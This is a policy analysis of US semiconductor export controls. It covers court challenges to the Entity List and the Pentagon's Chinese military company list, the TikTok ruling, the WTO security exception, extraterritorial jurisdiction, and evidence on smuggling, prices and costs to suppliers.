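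The court rejected Changji's argument. Another provision lets the department take any other action necessary to carry out the statute, whose stated aims include protecting human rights. To win, Changji had to show that the department had plainly violated a "clear and mandatory" prohibition, and a routine misreading of the statute was not enough. The court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, the long, desperate throw in American football, and added that judges owe the government extra deference on foreign policy and national security. It also declined to examine whether the evidence supported the listing.

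This standard would make the Remote Access Rule hard to overturn, even though WilmerHale doubts that the statute covers all of it. Opponents could cite the Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has not passed, but Changji made the same kind of argument about a bill that would have added human rights abuses to the grounds for listing. The court answered that an unenacted bill could not create a clear prohibition.

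Few companies sue, probably mainly because of the legal standard. A listed company can instead ask the End-User Review Committee to remove it, which costs less and doesn't antagonize the officials who will decide. American chip suppliers could afford a lawsuit, but they need BIS to approve their other sales, so they also have reason not to antagonize it. Changji's parent company, Esquel, gained little from suing. Just Style's *Esquel workers globally pay price for US shoddy enforcement action* reports that Esquel and the Commerce Department could not reach a resolution.

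### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

Section 1260H of the 2021 defense authorization act requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. The Pentagon can't contract with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it also can't buy their products through other contractors. The list doesn't restrict chip sales, but the Pentagon bases it on ties to the Chinese state similar to those that concern the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An update in June 2026 added dozens of companies, including some of China's largest, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). Congress did not exempt listing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), so courts can review the evidence for them.

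Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, won the first important case, which concerned an earlier Pentagon list of companies that Americans could not invest in. The Pentagon's evidence included Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. In March 2021, Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the restrictions on Xiaomi for lack of "substantial evidence" of military ties, and in May the Pentagon removed it from the list, according to The Epoch Times' *Chinese Military Firms Challenge Pentagon to Reverse Trump's Investment Ban* (2021). Contreras also suspended the ban for Luokung, another Chinese technology company, in May.

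The Pentagon made a more basic mistake with WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for drug makers. When it listed WuXi in June 2026, its only explanation was one sentence alleging that the company was indirectly owned by the state and indirectly affiliated with the army and the defense industry regulator. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg found that the Pentagon had misread a web page. It thought AVIC, a state-owned group, held 5.32 percent of WuXi, when an AVIC fund had actually put 5.32 percent of its own portfolio into WuXi shares. Those shares were worth about $200,000, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company, so the Pentagon had overstated the stake by a factor of more than 5,000.

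The alleged link to the army was no stronger. A WuXi subsidiary had served as an outside laboratory for a study at a military hospital, for which a European drug company was the applicant. Boasberg suspended the designation on 7 August, noting that customers had dropped or paused work with WuXi within weeks of the listing. According to *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), the Pentagon removed the company in November but reserved the right to list it again.

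Courts are much less willing to reject an inference that the evidence could support. In September 2025, Judge Paul Friedman ruled against DJI, the Chinese drone maker, even though he rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons for listing it. He accepted one reason, that DJI knowingly received help from the Chinese government through science programs linked to military planning. PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025) quotes his view that the Pentagon deserved "significant deference" on national security.

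On appeal, the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026) agreed that the evidence for this help was sufficient. China's planning agency had named DJI, along with more than 1,600 others, a "National Enterprise Technology Center", and a news article described the subsidies and tax breaks that such centers enjoy. DJI objected that being eligible for benefits didn't prove it had received any. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably infer that it had, since companies usually take available tax breaks.

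But DJI won on another point. The Pentagon also had to explain how DJI contributed to China's defense industry, and the public version of its report blacked out all of that explanation except the heading. Friedman had relied instead on arguments from the government's lawyers. The appeals court sent the case back because judges may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. Friedman can now read the secret version of the report. DJI remains on the list, and in June 2026 the Pentagon gave new reasons for including it.

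Alibaba is also suing over its place on the list. That case is pending, but on 26 October Alibaba won an injunction against a related rule that barred the Pentagon from contracting with companies that share lobbyists with a listed company, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban* reports that all of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen, had quit after the listing.

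Alibaba now faces both systems. It can make the Pentagon show a judge its evidence of military ties. But its subsidiary Apex, which BIS put on the Entity List in November over links to Megaspeed, has no comparable way to have a judge review whether a loan and a business relationship justified the listing.

There are good reasons to let BIS act quickly. Officials may rely on intelligence they can't publish, and a long lawsuit could give a company time to stockpile chips. But secrecy alone doesn't justify excluding the courts, because the Pentagon can show a judge classified evidence in private. A judge discovered the WuXi error by reading the source. BIS has to convince several departments before it lists a company, which should catch some mistakes, but nobody outside the government checks whether it does.

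### The right to answer before a decision

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty or property without due process. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit applied this to a decision based on foreign ownership. Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, had bought four wind farm companies in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign acquisitions for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The court did not question his judgment of the risk, but it held that because Ralls already owned the wind farms under Oregon law, the government should have shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply.

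In August 2026, the same court extended this protection to the Pentagon's list. Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars, had lost its case before Friedman in 2025. He held that a company could contribute to China's defense industry without supplying it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reversed his judgment without deciding whether Hesai belonged on the list.

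Hesai relied on a doctrine called "stigma-plus", under which a company can claim due process if the government damages its reputation and also changes its legal rights, even if the government has taken none of its property. The label "Chinese military company" damaged Hesai's reputation, and the automatic ban on certain government contracts changed its legal rights. The Pentagon should therefore have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and considered a written reply before making the final decision.

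DJI had lost on due process four days earlier, largely because of how its lawyers argued the point. They claimed the listing had broadly shut the company out of its trade, which was hard to believe because DJI sells most of the world's drones. They did not develop the argument about government contracts that won Hesai's case.

The Pentagon argued that a warning would let companies hide their ties by moving assets or concealing owners. The court accepted that officials can sometimes act without notice, but said they must explain the danger in the particular case. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so it would have learned little from a warning. The ruling gives Hesai a chance to reply but doesn't take it off the list in the meantime.

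The ruling could eventually matter for the Entity List. One of the precedents behind the stigma-plus doctrine, *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), concerned a police chief who posted notices in liquor stores forbidding them to sell to a named woman. An Entity List notice forbids exporters to supply a named company, so a listed company's case would resemble *Constantineau* more closely than Hesai's did. The APA exemption shouldn't block a constitutional claim, because it doesn't cancel constitutional rights. But BIS would have a better reason than the Pentagon for acting without advance notice, because a company that knew it was about to be listed might stockpile.

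Many companies on the Entity List can't invoke the Constitution. The D.C. Circuit held in 1999 that a foreign organization with no property or presence in the United States has no due process rights. Section 1260H covers only companies that operate in the country directly or indirectly, so companies on that list can usually meet this requirement. A data center in Johor whose only connection with the United States is its Nvidia servers probably can't.

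A foreign firm that owns an American affiliate may still be unable to claim constitutional rights. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, even if closely affiliated with American ones, because they are separate legal entities. The Affiliates Rule restricts a listed company's majority-owned subsidiaries despite their legal separation from it, but that separation may still prevent a foreign subsidiary from relying on its owner's constitutional rights.

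### TikTok and the forced sale

*TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025) is the Supreme Court's most important decision on a law that makes access depend on foreign ownership. The law at issue, passed in April 2024, bars app stores and hosting companies from serving an app that a "foreign adversary" controls. It names TikTok and its parent, ByteDance, and lets the president add other large platforms after finding that they threaten national security.

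For those platforms, the law covers any company that is based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, is at least 20 percent owned by people or companies from those countries, or is under their direction. The ownership threshold is much lower than the 50 percent in the Affiliates Rule. TikTok could avoid the ban if ByteDance sold it and the sale ended Chinese control, any cooperation on its recommendation algorithm and any data sharing.

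The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. The law regulated who could own TikTok, but a ban would also have shut down a platform for speech with 170 million American users.

The Court then chose how strictly to review the law. A law that restricts speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. TikTok argued that Congress wanted to control content because it feared Beijing would manipulate what Americans saw. But the government also wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, a reason unrelated to what anyone posted. The Court thought ByteDance's exposure to Chinese control and the scale of TikTok's data collection explained why the law singled out TikTok. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

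TikTok objected that China had better ways to spy and had not been shown to use TikTok's data for spying. The Court answered that Congress could act on a reasonable prediction, given that Chinese law requires companies to assist the intelligence services. TikTok had also offered to store American data separately under outside supervision, but officials doubted that they could verify compliance, and the Court deferred to their judgment. The Court also concluded that Congress would have passed the law to protect data even if it had not been worried about manipulation.

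No justice dissented. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have held outright that the First Amendment applied. Justice Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral but thought it would survive even strict scrutiny. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow. It depended on TikTok's size, its exposure to a foreign adversary and the sensitivity of its data, and a law aimed at another speaker would need a separate analysis.

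The main objection to the TikTok decision is that TikTok lost because of what China might make ByteDance do, which TikTok could not have changed by behaving well. The best reply is that a sale would have removed the danger and let people keep using the app to speak. That reply is weaker if China forbids the sale or no buyer can afford it.

In the TikTok ruling, the Supreme Court accepted a home government's legal power over a company as a reason to restrict that company without proof of misconduct. This is the part of the ruling that most helps the government defend chip controls. The reasoning about data collection helps less, since a Shanghai bank that rents servers in Johor isn't collecting information about Americans. But the government may not need that help. Buying a server isn't speech, so a court would probably review an ownership test for chip buyers more leniently than the Supreme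 Court reviewed the TikTok law.

President Trump delayed enforcement for about a year, until a January 2026 deal left ByteDance with 19.9 percent of a new company for TikTok's American business, just under the threshold.

### Trade rules and the security exception

Governments can challenge each other's export controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO). China did so in December 2022, two months after the first broad American chip controls, saying they threatened "the stability of the global industrial supply chains" (The Sun's *China starts WTO dispute against US chip export curbs*). The complaint relies partly on two rules in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article I, the most-favored-nation rule, requires a member that gives an advantage to goods bound for one country to give the same advantage to like goods bound for every other member. Article XI forbids bans and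 other restrictions on exports, apart from duties and taxes.

A license requirement that BIS usually refuses to waive almost certainly restricts exports under Article XI of the GATT. Article I prohibits discrimination between destination countries, so it fits controls on shipments to China but applies awkwardly to the headquarters test. If BIS lets a supplier ship to one company in Singapore but not to a Chinese-owned company there, both shipments have the same destination, and only the buyers' ownership differs.

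The United States would therefore have to rely on the security exception in Article XXI. It lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, two of which could apply to chips. One is trade in arms, or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military. The other is a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

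The United States reads "which it considers" as covering the whole provision, so that each government alone decides whether it has met the conditions. Russia made a similar argument when Ukraine challenged its limits on road and rail transit. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that reading, because the provision's list of circumstances would serve no purpose if a government could decide for itself whether one of them existed. The panel made its own finding on whether there was an emergency, which it defined as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. After finding that there was one, it required Russia only to state its security interests in good faith and show that the measures were not implausible as a way to protect them. Russia met that test and won the case.

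Later panels used the same general approach, with different results.

| Dispute | Measure | Result of the security defense |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine against Russia, 2019 | Limits on road and rail transit | Accepted |
| Qatar against Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Keeping a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers; not prosecuting a pirate broadcaster | Accepted for the first, rejected for the second |
| China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey against the US, 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminum | Rejected: no war or emergency |
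| Hong Kong against the US, 2022 | Making Hong Kong goods carry the label "China" | Rejected: the situation was not grave enough |

The two American defeats would help China in the chip case. Relations between Washington and Beijing are tense, but the two countries trade heavily and have extended a truce, so a panel might not find that there is an emergency. The clause on military supplies gives the United States a better argument. If China's military-civil fusion works as BIS describes, chips sold to a private company may indirectly supply the army. China would reply that the rules also cover banks and hospitals, and that Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for rare earths. The United States could answer that it needs those minerals for weapons, and that answer would do well under the 2019 panel's lenient plausibility test.

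The United States doesn't accept that WTO panels can review issues of national security. After the steel ruling, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2022) said it had held this position for over 70 years. Johnson, in *WTO Panel Finds Against US Section 232 Tariffs, USTR Slams Findings*, calls this "a self-serving reinterpretation of history" and points to the country's leading role in drafting the GATT in 1947. The drafting record partly supports him, because an American delegate warned at the time that too broad an exception would let countries pass off commercial measures as security ones.

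USTR (2025) argues from principle that only a government can judge what its society considers essential to its security, and that disputes about such judgments drag a trade organization into politics. This argument is persuasive about how much risk a country should accept, but less persuasive about whether an emergency exists, since others can observe that.

The United States' *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026) asked members to formally adopt the American reading, under which a panel would only note that a government had invoked the exception. The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in 2024, but it had also said that a country that lost trade could bring a "non-violation" claim, which seeks compensation for lost benefits whether or not the measure broke the rules. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on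 the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the Trump administration still supports that remedy, which its proposal on security doesn't mention. Without it, any government could escape the trade rules by citing security, and owe no compensation.

USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's complaint as pending and records no step after February 2023, when the United States answered requests from Russia and Taiwan to join the consultations. China may see little point in continuing, because it couldn't get a final ruling. The WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019. In September 2026, the United States refused for the 100th time to let others fill the vacancies, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*.

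A government that loses before a WTO panel can appeal to a body that doesn't function. *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports* explains that the American appeal in the steel cases put them on hold indefinitely, so the United States did not have to change its tariffs. In January 2026 a panel upheld China's complaint about American clean energy tax credits (The Business Times' *WTO panel backs China in case against US clean energy subsidies*). The United States appealed within weeks, leaving the case in limbo (ABC Color's *EEUU apela y deja en el limbo la disputa con China*, 2026). The WTO's General Council met in October but made no decisions on reform (Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

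The same rules once restrained China. In 2014 the WTO ruled against its export quotas on rare earths, in cases brought by the United States, the European Union and Japan, and China abolished the quotas. If those governments challenged its newer rare-earth controls, China could invoke the security exception, and the United States would find it awkward to object.

### Rules that bind companies abroad

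A country may normally regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or involves its nationals. International law also lets it act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security or has serious effects at home. American chip rules, such as the foreign direct product rule, often base jurisdiction on the origin of the technology instead.

In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop a Soviet gas pipeline by extending export controls to American companies' foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under license. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality. A court in The Hague ordered Sensor, an American-owned Dutch company, to deliver equipment despite the American ban, because Sensor was Dutch and none of the accepted grounds for American jurisdiction applied. The administration lifted the controls that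 November.

The United States can argue that buyers accept its conditions when they choose to use its technology. This argument fits a new purchase with clear terms. It fits less well when a data center bought its chips before November 2026 and then learned that it needed a license to keep a client. The argument also assumes that buyers have a real choice, but the controls work largely because few substitutes exist.

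How BIS enforces a restriction also affects how easy it is to justify. If BIS refuses to let American companies supply a Malaysian data center in future, it is mostly deciding what its own country's companies may sell, which few would dispute outside trade law. Fining a foreign company for selling foreign-made goods to another foreign company is harder to justify. BIS fined Bosch for this over sensors for Huawei, but Bosch agreed to pay, so no court examined whether the fine was justified.

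Some governments respond with blocking statutes like China's. The European Union adopted its own in 1996 against American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It covers only the laws named in its annex, which do not include the American chip rules, so a European data center can drop a Chinese client to comply with those rules without violating the statute.

The EU's experience shows how hard such statutes are to apply. Telekom Deutschland canceled its contracts with Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, without giving a reason. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that a company may usually end a contract without explaining why, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying a blocked American law, the company has to prove another motive. The court also told German judges to consider whether forcing Telekom to continue would expose it to disproportionate losses, since its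 parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The companies that depend most on the American market, over which Washington has the most leverage, may thus have the best excuse for obeying American law.

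## Whether the conditions work and what they cost

Courts seldom overturn BIS's chip rules, so the main question is whether their benefits justify their costs. The economic case for conditions on ties is that a buyer who can't import a chip will use the cheapest way around the ban. If Chinese companies can rent the chip in Johor, the import ban costs them little. Closing the rental route pushes them toward smuggled chips or less capable Chinese ones, so they get less computing power for their money. The restriction can therefore work even if some chips are still smuggled in.

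At recent prices, using a smuggled server costs about 50 percent more than renting the same chips in the United States, which shows how much the rental route was worth. A server with eight B300 chips costs about $3 million on China's black market, or about $10.70 per chip per hour over four years of constant use, before electricity. Renting a B300 in the United States cost $7.19 an hour in late November 2026.

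Critics argue that China will develop substitutes while American suppliers lose sales. Sellers must also pay to check their customers, harmless companies lose access, and foreign partners may switch to suppliers with fewer conditions.

### What the price gap shows

TechRadar reports that in October 2026 a B300 "rack" sold for about $2.8 million in China and about $600,000 elsewhere. These figures probably refer to an eight-chip server, since Indosat paid about $3 million for each full rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Ferreira's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026) reports that in November sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the US price. But Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) relays US listings of $770,000 to $1.2 million, which would make the Chinese price only 2.5 to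 4 times as high.

Even the smallest of these price gaps shows that the restrictions limit the supply of servers in China. If smugglers could easily bring in as many servers as Chinese buyers wanted, competition among them would push the price down toward the US level.

But the price gap doesn't show which restriction caused it. Nvidia's B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and 7 million, or about $1 million, by April 2026. Industry sources in The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* blamed strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* adds that Chinese customs had held up chips Washington had approved, so Beijing caused some of the scarcity. Most of the increase came before BIS announced the Remote Access Rule on 16 November.

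Rents are better evidence of that rule's effect. 方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that B300 rents in China have risen nearly 10 percent since mid-November, while US rents have fallen. This fits Asian data centers' attempts to resell spare capacity to American buyers. However, the Chinese figure comes from a single reseller, and US rents were already falling before the rule.

A high black-market price for servers does not show that Chinese AI is progressing more slowly. It is the price of one more server, which can be well above the average price Chinese developers pay. Suppose a developer gets 90 percent of its computing power at the normal price and pays five times as much for the rest. Its average cost rises by 40 percent, which is substantial but far less than the black-market price suggests. Prices can also rise because AI companies are doing well and want more chips.

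Developers can also do more with the chips they have. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that Chinese developers have responded to the restrictions by making their models more efficient, in part by accepting less precise calculations. In July 2025 Moonshot's Kimi K2 immediately reached the top of the global leaderboards, but users found it very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The chip shortage limited the number of people who could use the model more than it limited the model's quality.

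### What Chinese developers say

Moonshot now expects the shortage to affect training too. It usually releases a major model every six months, but the wait could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. One source said that China didn't have enough spare capacity to make up the loss, and that Moonshot's next flagship might not appear until around the middle of 2027. This is the most direct evidence that a condition on ties could slow AI development, but it is a forecast about a complete cutoff. Under the Remote Access Rule, Moonshot can still rent small amounts of computing power, and its providers can apply for licenses to supply more.

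Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source partly blamed American companies' defenses against distillation. The Remote Access Rule came too late in the month to explain much of the delay, although the source thought the rule could push the release into 2027. Z.AI released a model with 750 billion parameters that month, which it says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion.

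In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested a way to tell the two causes apart. Anti-distillation measures mainly affect post-training, which refines an existing model, while limits on rented computing power mainly affect pretraining, which builds a new one. If Chinese companies keep updating their models on time but take longer to release new ones, the limits on computing power will be the more likely cause.

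### How many chips get through

Estimates of China's computing power usually convert every chip into the number of H100s that would match its speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources.

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Imported legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
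| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about 37 percent of China's total. It started with known projects, such as ByteDance's in Johor, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The Institute for Progress puts the 2026 share lower, at 23 percent. Either figure would make renting a major source, so the Remote Access Rule is at least aimed at something important. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can train large models on distant chips, but Moonshot reportedly trains its models this way.

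The latest smuggling estimate is higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI, a research group, made two estimates and combined them:

- The first starts with publicly alleged diversions, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this for allegations that may be false and raises it for undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter. The median is about 530,000.
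- The second multiplies the number of black-market vendors in China by what each might sell, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is about 700,000.

The first estimate depends heavily on the Super Micro prosecution and the allegations against Megaspeed. Together they account for nearly nine-tenths of the diverted chips on Epoch's list, and no court has decided either. Epoch allows that few or none of Megaspeed's missing chips may have reached China, but establishing how many did could still change the estimate substantially.

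The estimates from ChinaTalk and Epoch roughly agree, but they aren't independent, because ChinaTalk started from an earlier estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch borrowed part of the center's method. Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though countries' trade figures can also differ for other, innocent reasons.

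Epoch's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times its median for 2024. Epoch attributes part of the growth to tighter US controls, which made smuggling more profitable. The Remote Access Rule could also increase smuggling. If it does, some Chinese companies will move from foreign data centers, which could at least report what the companies do, to servers in China that American officials can't inspect.

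### What American suppliers lose

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) is the most detailed study of the costs. Economists at the New York Fed, the Federal Reserve Board and the University of Massachusetts examined what happened to American companies when BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a restricted list. They matched the lists to a database of suppliers and customers, then compared each affected supplier with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison ran from three years before the listing to three years after.

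In the 20 days after a listing, affected suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent more than expected from market movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 together lost about $130 billion. Their revenue fell 8.6 percent and their employment 6.6 percent relative to similar companies, while their investment did not change significantly. Banks also lent them less and charged them higher interest.

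The $130 billion is what investors thought the listings would cost, not a yearly loss of income. The estimates for revenue and jobs may be a little high, because the main analysis left out 17 suppliers whose share price had fallen more after a later listing of the same customer than after the first. The paper reports that including them gives similar but less precise results.

Suppliers also dropped customers that BIS had not listed. They ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with other Chinese customers than similar companies did, and formed at least 60 percent fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared that BIS would list these customers next or that the customers would resell to listed companies. These figures are the best measurement so far of the harm to companies that BIS had not accused of anything. They also support the US-China Business Council's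 claim that exporters drop doubtful customers.

Suppliers did not make up for the lost business elsewhere. Over the next three years, they did not gain a significant number of American customers, and the share of their customers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and the European Union did not grow. The listed Chinese companies adapted better, finding new Chinese suppliers and keeping about the same number of suppliers overall. Revenue also rose at foreign companies that already supplied them, especially those based in US-allied countries, so the American controls apparently moved some sales to America's allies.

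Nvidia's position today is different because no allied company offers a close substitute for its best chips, and US rules cover advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Nvidia can probably find other buyers for most of the chips that China can't have. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China. Losing that revenue would hurt the company more if the AI boom slowed and it had chips to spare.

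Newer research finds that the costs spread further. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that companies affected by the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia also exported less of other products and less to other countries, and that their average payroll fell. The share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so such costs may now affect many more companies. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, finds that mutual funds holding shares in affected suppliers earned lower returns, and that fund managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China.

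None of these studies puts a value on the security benefit. A loss of $130 billion could be worth accepting if the controls prevented a serious military threat, but even a much smaller loss would be wasteful if Chinese companies switched suppliers.

### The bill in Southeast Asia

The Remote Access Rule also imposes costs on companies that are neither Chinese nor American. The investment bank Natixis estimates that 32 percent of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has Chinese owners or tenants, according to The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*. The share would be 63 percent if every unidentified tenant were Chinese. Malaysia and Thailand are the most exposed, at more than 45 percent each, while Singapore's share is about 15 percent.

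Much of this capacity was built with borrowed money. Data centers in Southeast Asia have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023, with 31 percent coming from the region's banks. Natixis cites a model in which a cluster of B200 chips bought mostly with debt has to be rented out about 80 percent of the time to cover its monthly costs. An operator that rents out 90 percent of its chips, a third of those to one Chinese client, would fall to 60 percent if it lost that client.

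Other analysts are less worried. In The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*, one predicts a "slowdown, not a halt", and Keppel, a Singapore data center operator, expects no significant effect on its business. CGS International, a brokerage, expects the big American cloud companies to gain. Digital Realty, which is choosing tenants for a new building in Singapore, may favor those that can import chips more easily. If many operators do the same, harmless local cloud companies whose licenses BIS eventually approves could still lose space to American competitors.

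### Are the controls building China's chip industry?

Chinese buyers are already switching from Nvidia to domestic chips. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 but may move up to half of that to Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*. Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes. But Chinese factories can't meet the demand, and sources expect total AI investment by China's cloud companies to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China."

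Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and that this figure could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. Chip quality has also been a problem. In 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Developers have kept working with Huawei since then, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs.

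Critics think the controls will help China in the end. *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that they limit China's access to the best technology in the short term but have made its effort to replace foreign chips more urgent and better coordinated. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that export controls have seldom stopped technology from spreading in the long run.

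There is good evidence that controls increase Chinese research. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues studied a 2007 US rule on civilian goods with military uses. They compared Chinese companies that imported the restricted goods with companies that imported goods the rule narrowly left out. The affected companies raised their research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent. However, in the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues found that sanctions in a technology reduced patenting by Chinese companies with American research partners and by American companies with Chinese partners.

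The two findings are compatible, because losing an imported part gives a company a reason to invent a replacement, while losing a research partner reduces its ability to invent. Neither finding shows that China can catch up in AI chips, since patents don't give Huawei the machines or memory it needs to make chips in large numbers.

China's own policy is another cause of the switch to Chinese chips. Business Today's *Blow to Nvidia?* (2025) reports that China's ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers covered even the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip that the US allowed it to buy. This suggests that China had reasons beyond the US controls to favor its own chips, though officials may also have feared that the US would cut off the H20 later, as it had for a few months that year. The controls have probably strengthened a policy that China would have followed anyway, by giving Huawei customers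 who would have preferred Nvidia.

Nvidia argues that data centers built on its chips are "the foundation that American model and application makers need to compete worldwide". On this view, each customer the US government turns away may learn to use Chinese chips and help pay for better ones. Officials seem to have reasoned similarly when they approved H200 sales to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

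Supporters of tight controls reply that Huawei can't yet replace Nvidia in China, let alone in the rest of the world. In a Hudson Institute piece, David Feith cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with American production of about 6.9 million. He also says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. If so, selling more chips to Chinese companies would help them now in return for an uncertain advantage later.

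For the next few years, the supporters have the stronger argument. Demand for Huawei's chips already exceeds what it can make, so sending it more customers won't increase its output much until it can get more chipmaking machines and memory. Restrictions on those supplies therefore probably hold Huawei back more than restrictions on renting Nvidia chips help it. Nvidia's argument will become stronger if Chinese factories overcome those limits, because Huawei could then use revenue from the customers it gained to pay for growth.

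### Where to set the threshold

A lower ownership threshold catches more evasion but also covers more harmless companies. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 companies have a shareholder on the Entity List, and 50 of them would secretly pass chips on to that shareholder.

| Ownership threshold | Companies covered | Evaders caught | Harmless companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 | 75 |
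| 25% | 300 | 40 | 260 |
| 10% | 700 | 48 | 652 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 25 percent catches 15 more evaders but also covers 185 more harmless companies, about 12 for each additional evader. Lowering it further to 10 percent catches 8 more evaders and covers another 392 harmless companies, or 49 for each.

If stopping an evader is worth $30 million and covering a harmless company costs $2 million, the first reduction brings a benefit of $450 million at a cost of $370 million. The second brings $240 million at a cost of $784 million. A government that valued security more highly might still choose 10 percent, but it should know that the second reduction costs $98 million for each additional evader it stops.

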